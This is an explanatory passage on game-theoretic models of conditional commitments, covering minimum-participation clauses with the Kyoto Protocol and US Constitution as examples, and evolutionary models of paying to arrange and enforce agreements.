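Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice similarly find in their model that identical countries may unanimously set the minimum membership below full participation, because each wants a chance to stay outside. The treaty can still attract more members than it would without a minimum. Countries that differ from one another may not agree so easily. In Weikard, Wangler and Freytag's model, a randomly chosen country proposes the minimum, and at least that country always free-rides.

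The order of signing affects who gets to stay out. Suppose the players in the contribution game decide one after another in public, and the contract needs six signatures. The first four can refuse because they know the remaining six will all be needed and will sign. The four who refuse end up with 18 each, and the six who sign end up with 10 each. Going first gave no such advantage when players signed up to the threshold game one at a time.

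Klis gives another reason for treaties that ask the same of every member to require less than full participation. Suppose contributing costs one of the ten players 35 instead of 8. She would get −5 if everyone contributed, so a contract that needs all ten fails. A contract that needs nine gives the other nine 19 each and her 27. The group's total is then 198, which is higher than the 193 it would get if she contributed too.

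The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, would bind the countries that ratified it only if enough others did too. Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No single country could block the treaty, since even the largest emitter, the United States, accounted for only about 36 per cent of those emissions.

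The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if enough countries ratified it, including industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's emissions. The United States government rejected the treaty in 2001. The remaining industrialised countries had 64 per cent of the emissions, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Enough countries had ratified by 2002, but their share of emissions remained at 44 per cent. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the treaty came into force on 16 February 2005.

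The clause protected countries from being bound when too few others had joined. It also gave Russia the bargaining power that Black and co-authors describe, although Russia had little to lose by ratifying, since its emissions were well below its target. The clause could not bring back the United States or make members keep their promises, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. A minimum-participation clause determines when an agreement takes effect, but members still need a reason to stay.

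The United States Constitution had a clause of the same kind, under which it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it. The earlier Articles of Confederation had required all thirteen states to approve any amendment, so a single state could block one. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, but its refusal delayed only its own entry, and by then it faced the prospect of being shut out of trade with the other states.

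### Paying to arrange a commitment

Somebody has to draw up a conditional agreement and get others to sign it. In evolutionary models of when this is worth the effort, players copy others who are doing better, so the habit of arranging agreements spreads only if it leaves players better off than those without it.

In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. Suppose that proposing mutual cooperation reduces a player's payoff by 0.5, and that she defects if her partner refuses. If he accepts and keeps his word, she gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 she would get if both defected. Proposing is therefore worthwhile whenever it reduces her payoff by less than 1, provided that partners keep their promises.

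A partner who accepts and then defects gets 3 instead of 2, so defecting is unattractive only if he must pay the proposer more than 1 in compensation. To leave her no worse off than under mutual defection, he must pay at least 1.5, which covers her loss and the cost of the arrangement. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, report that earlier models and experiments on such dilemmas agree that enforcement must be strong enough and that the benefit of cooperating must justify the cost of setting up the agreement.

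In one model, two firms do better if they choose different technologies. For example, a firm that adopts the better technology alone gets 2 and its rival gets 1, but if both adopt it, they get 0.5 each. The firms can commit to who adopts which technology, with the firm that gets the better one compensating the other. If arranging this costs 1 in total and they share the gains equally, each ends up with 1. Before that cost, the arrangement is worth up to 2 in total to firms that would otherwise both have adopted the better technology, and nothing to firms that would have chosen different technologies anyway. In groups of more than two firms, commitments helped most when the best outcome required a real mix of technologies, which is hard to reach without planning.

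*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) adds an institution with a limited budget to a similar game. The institution can reward firms for signing a commitment, and use what is left either to reward those who comply or to punish those who don't. Rewarding compliance produced more coordination than punishing violations at every budget tested. A likely reason is that firms can avoid punishment by not signing, but have to sign to get the reward for complying.

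Paying firms to sign could be counterproductive, because the money also went to firms that signed and then broke their word. In one version of the game, a firm with the better technology could gain 2 by keeping the compensation it owed, while the budget was only 1 per firm. Coordination stayed low in that version, and in the reward scheme it fell further as more of the budget went to signing. In another version, the firm gained only 0.5 by cheating, so a reward of 1 for compliance was enough to outweigh that gain. The paper concludes that a suitable split between encouraging firms to sign and making them comply works best, but the right split evidently depends on how much a firm can gain by cheating.

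The comparison favours rewards by assuming that a unit of money has the same effect whether the institution spends it on a reward or a punishment. If every firm complies, the institution has to keep paying rewards, while the threat of punishment costs it nothing.
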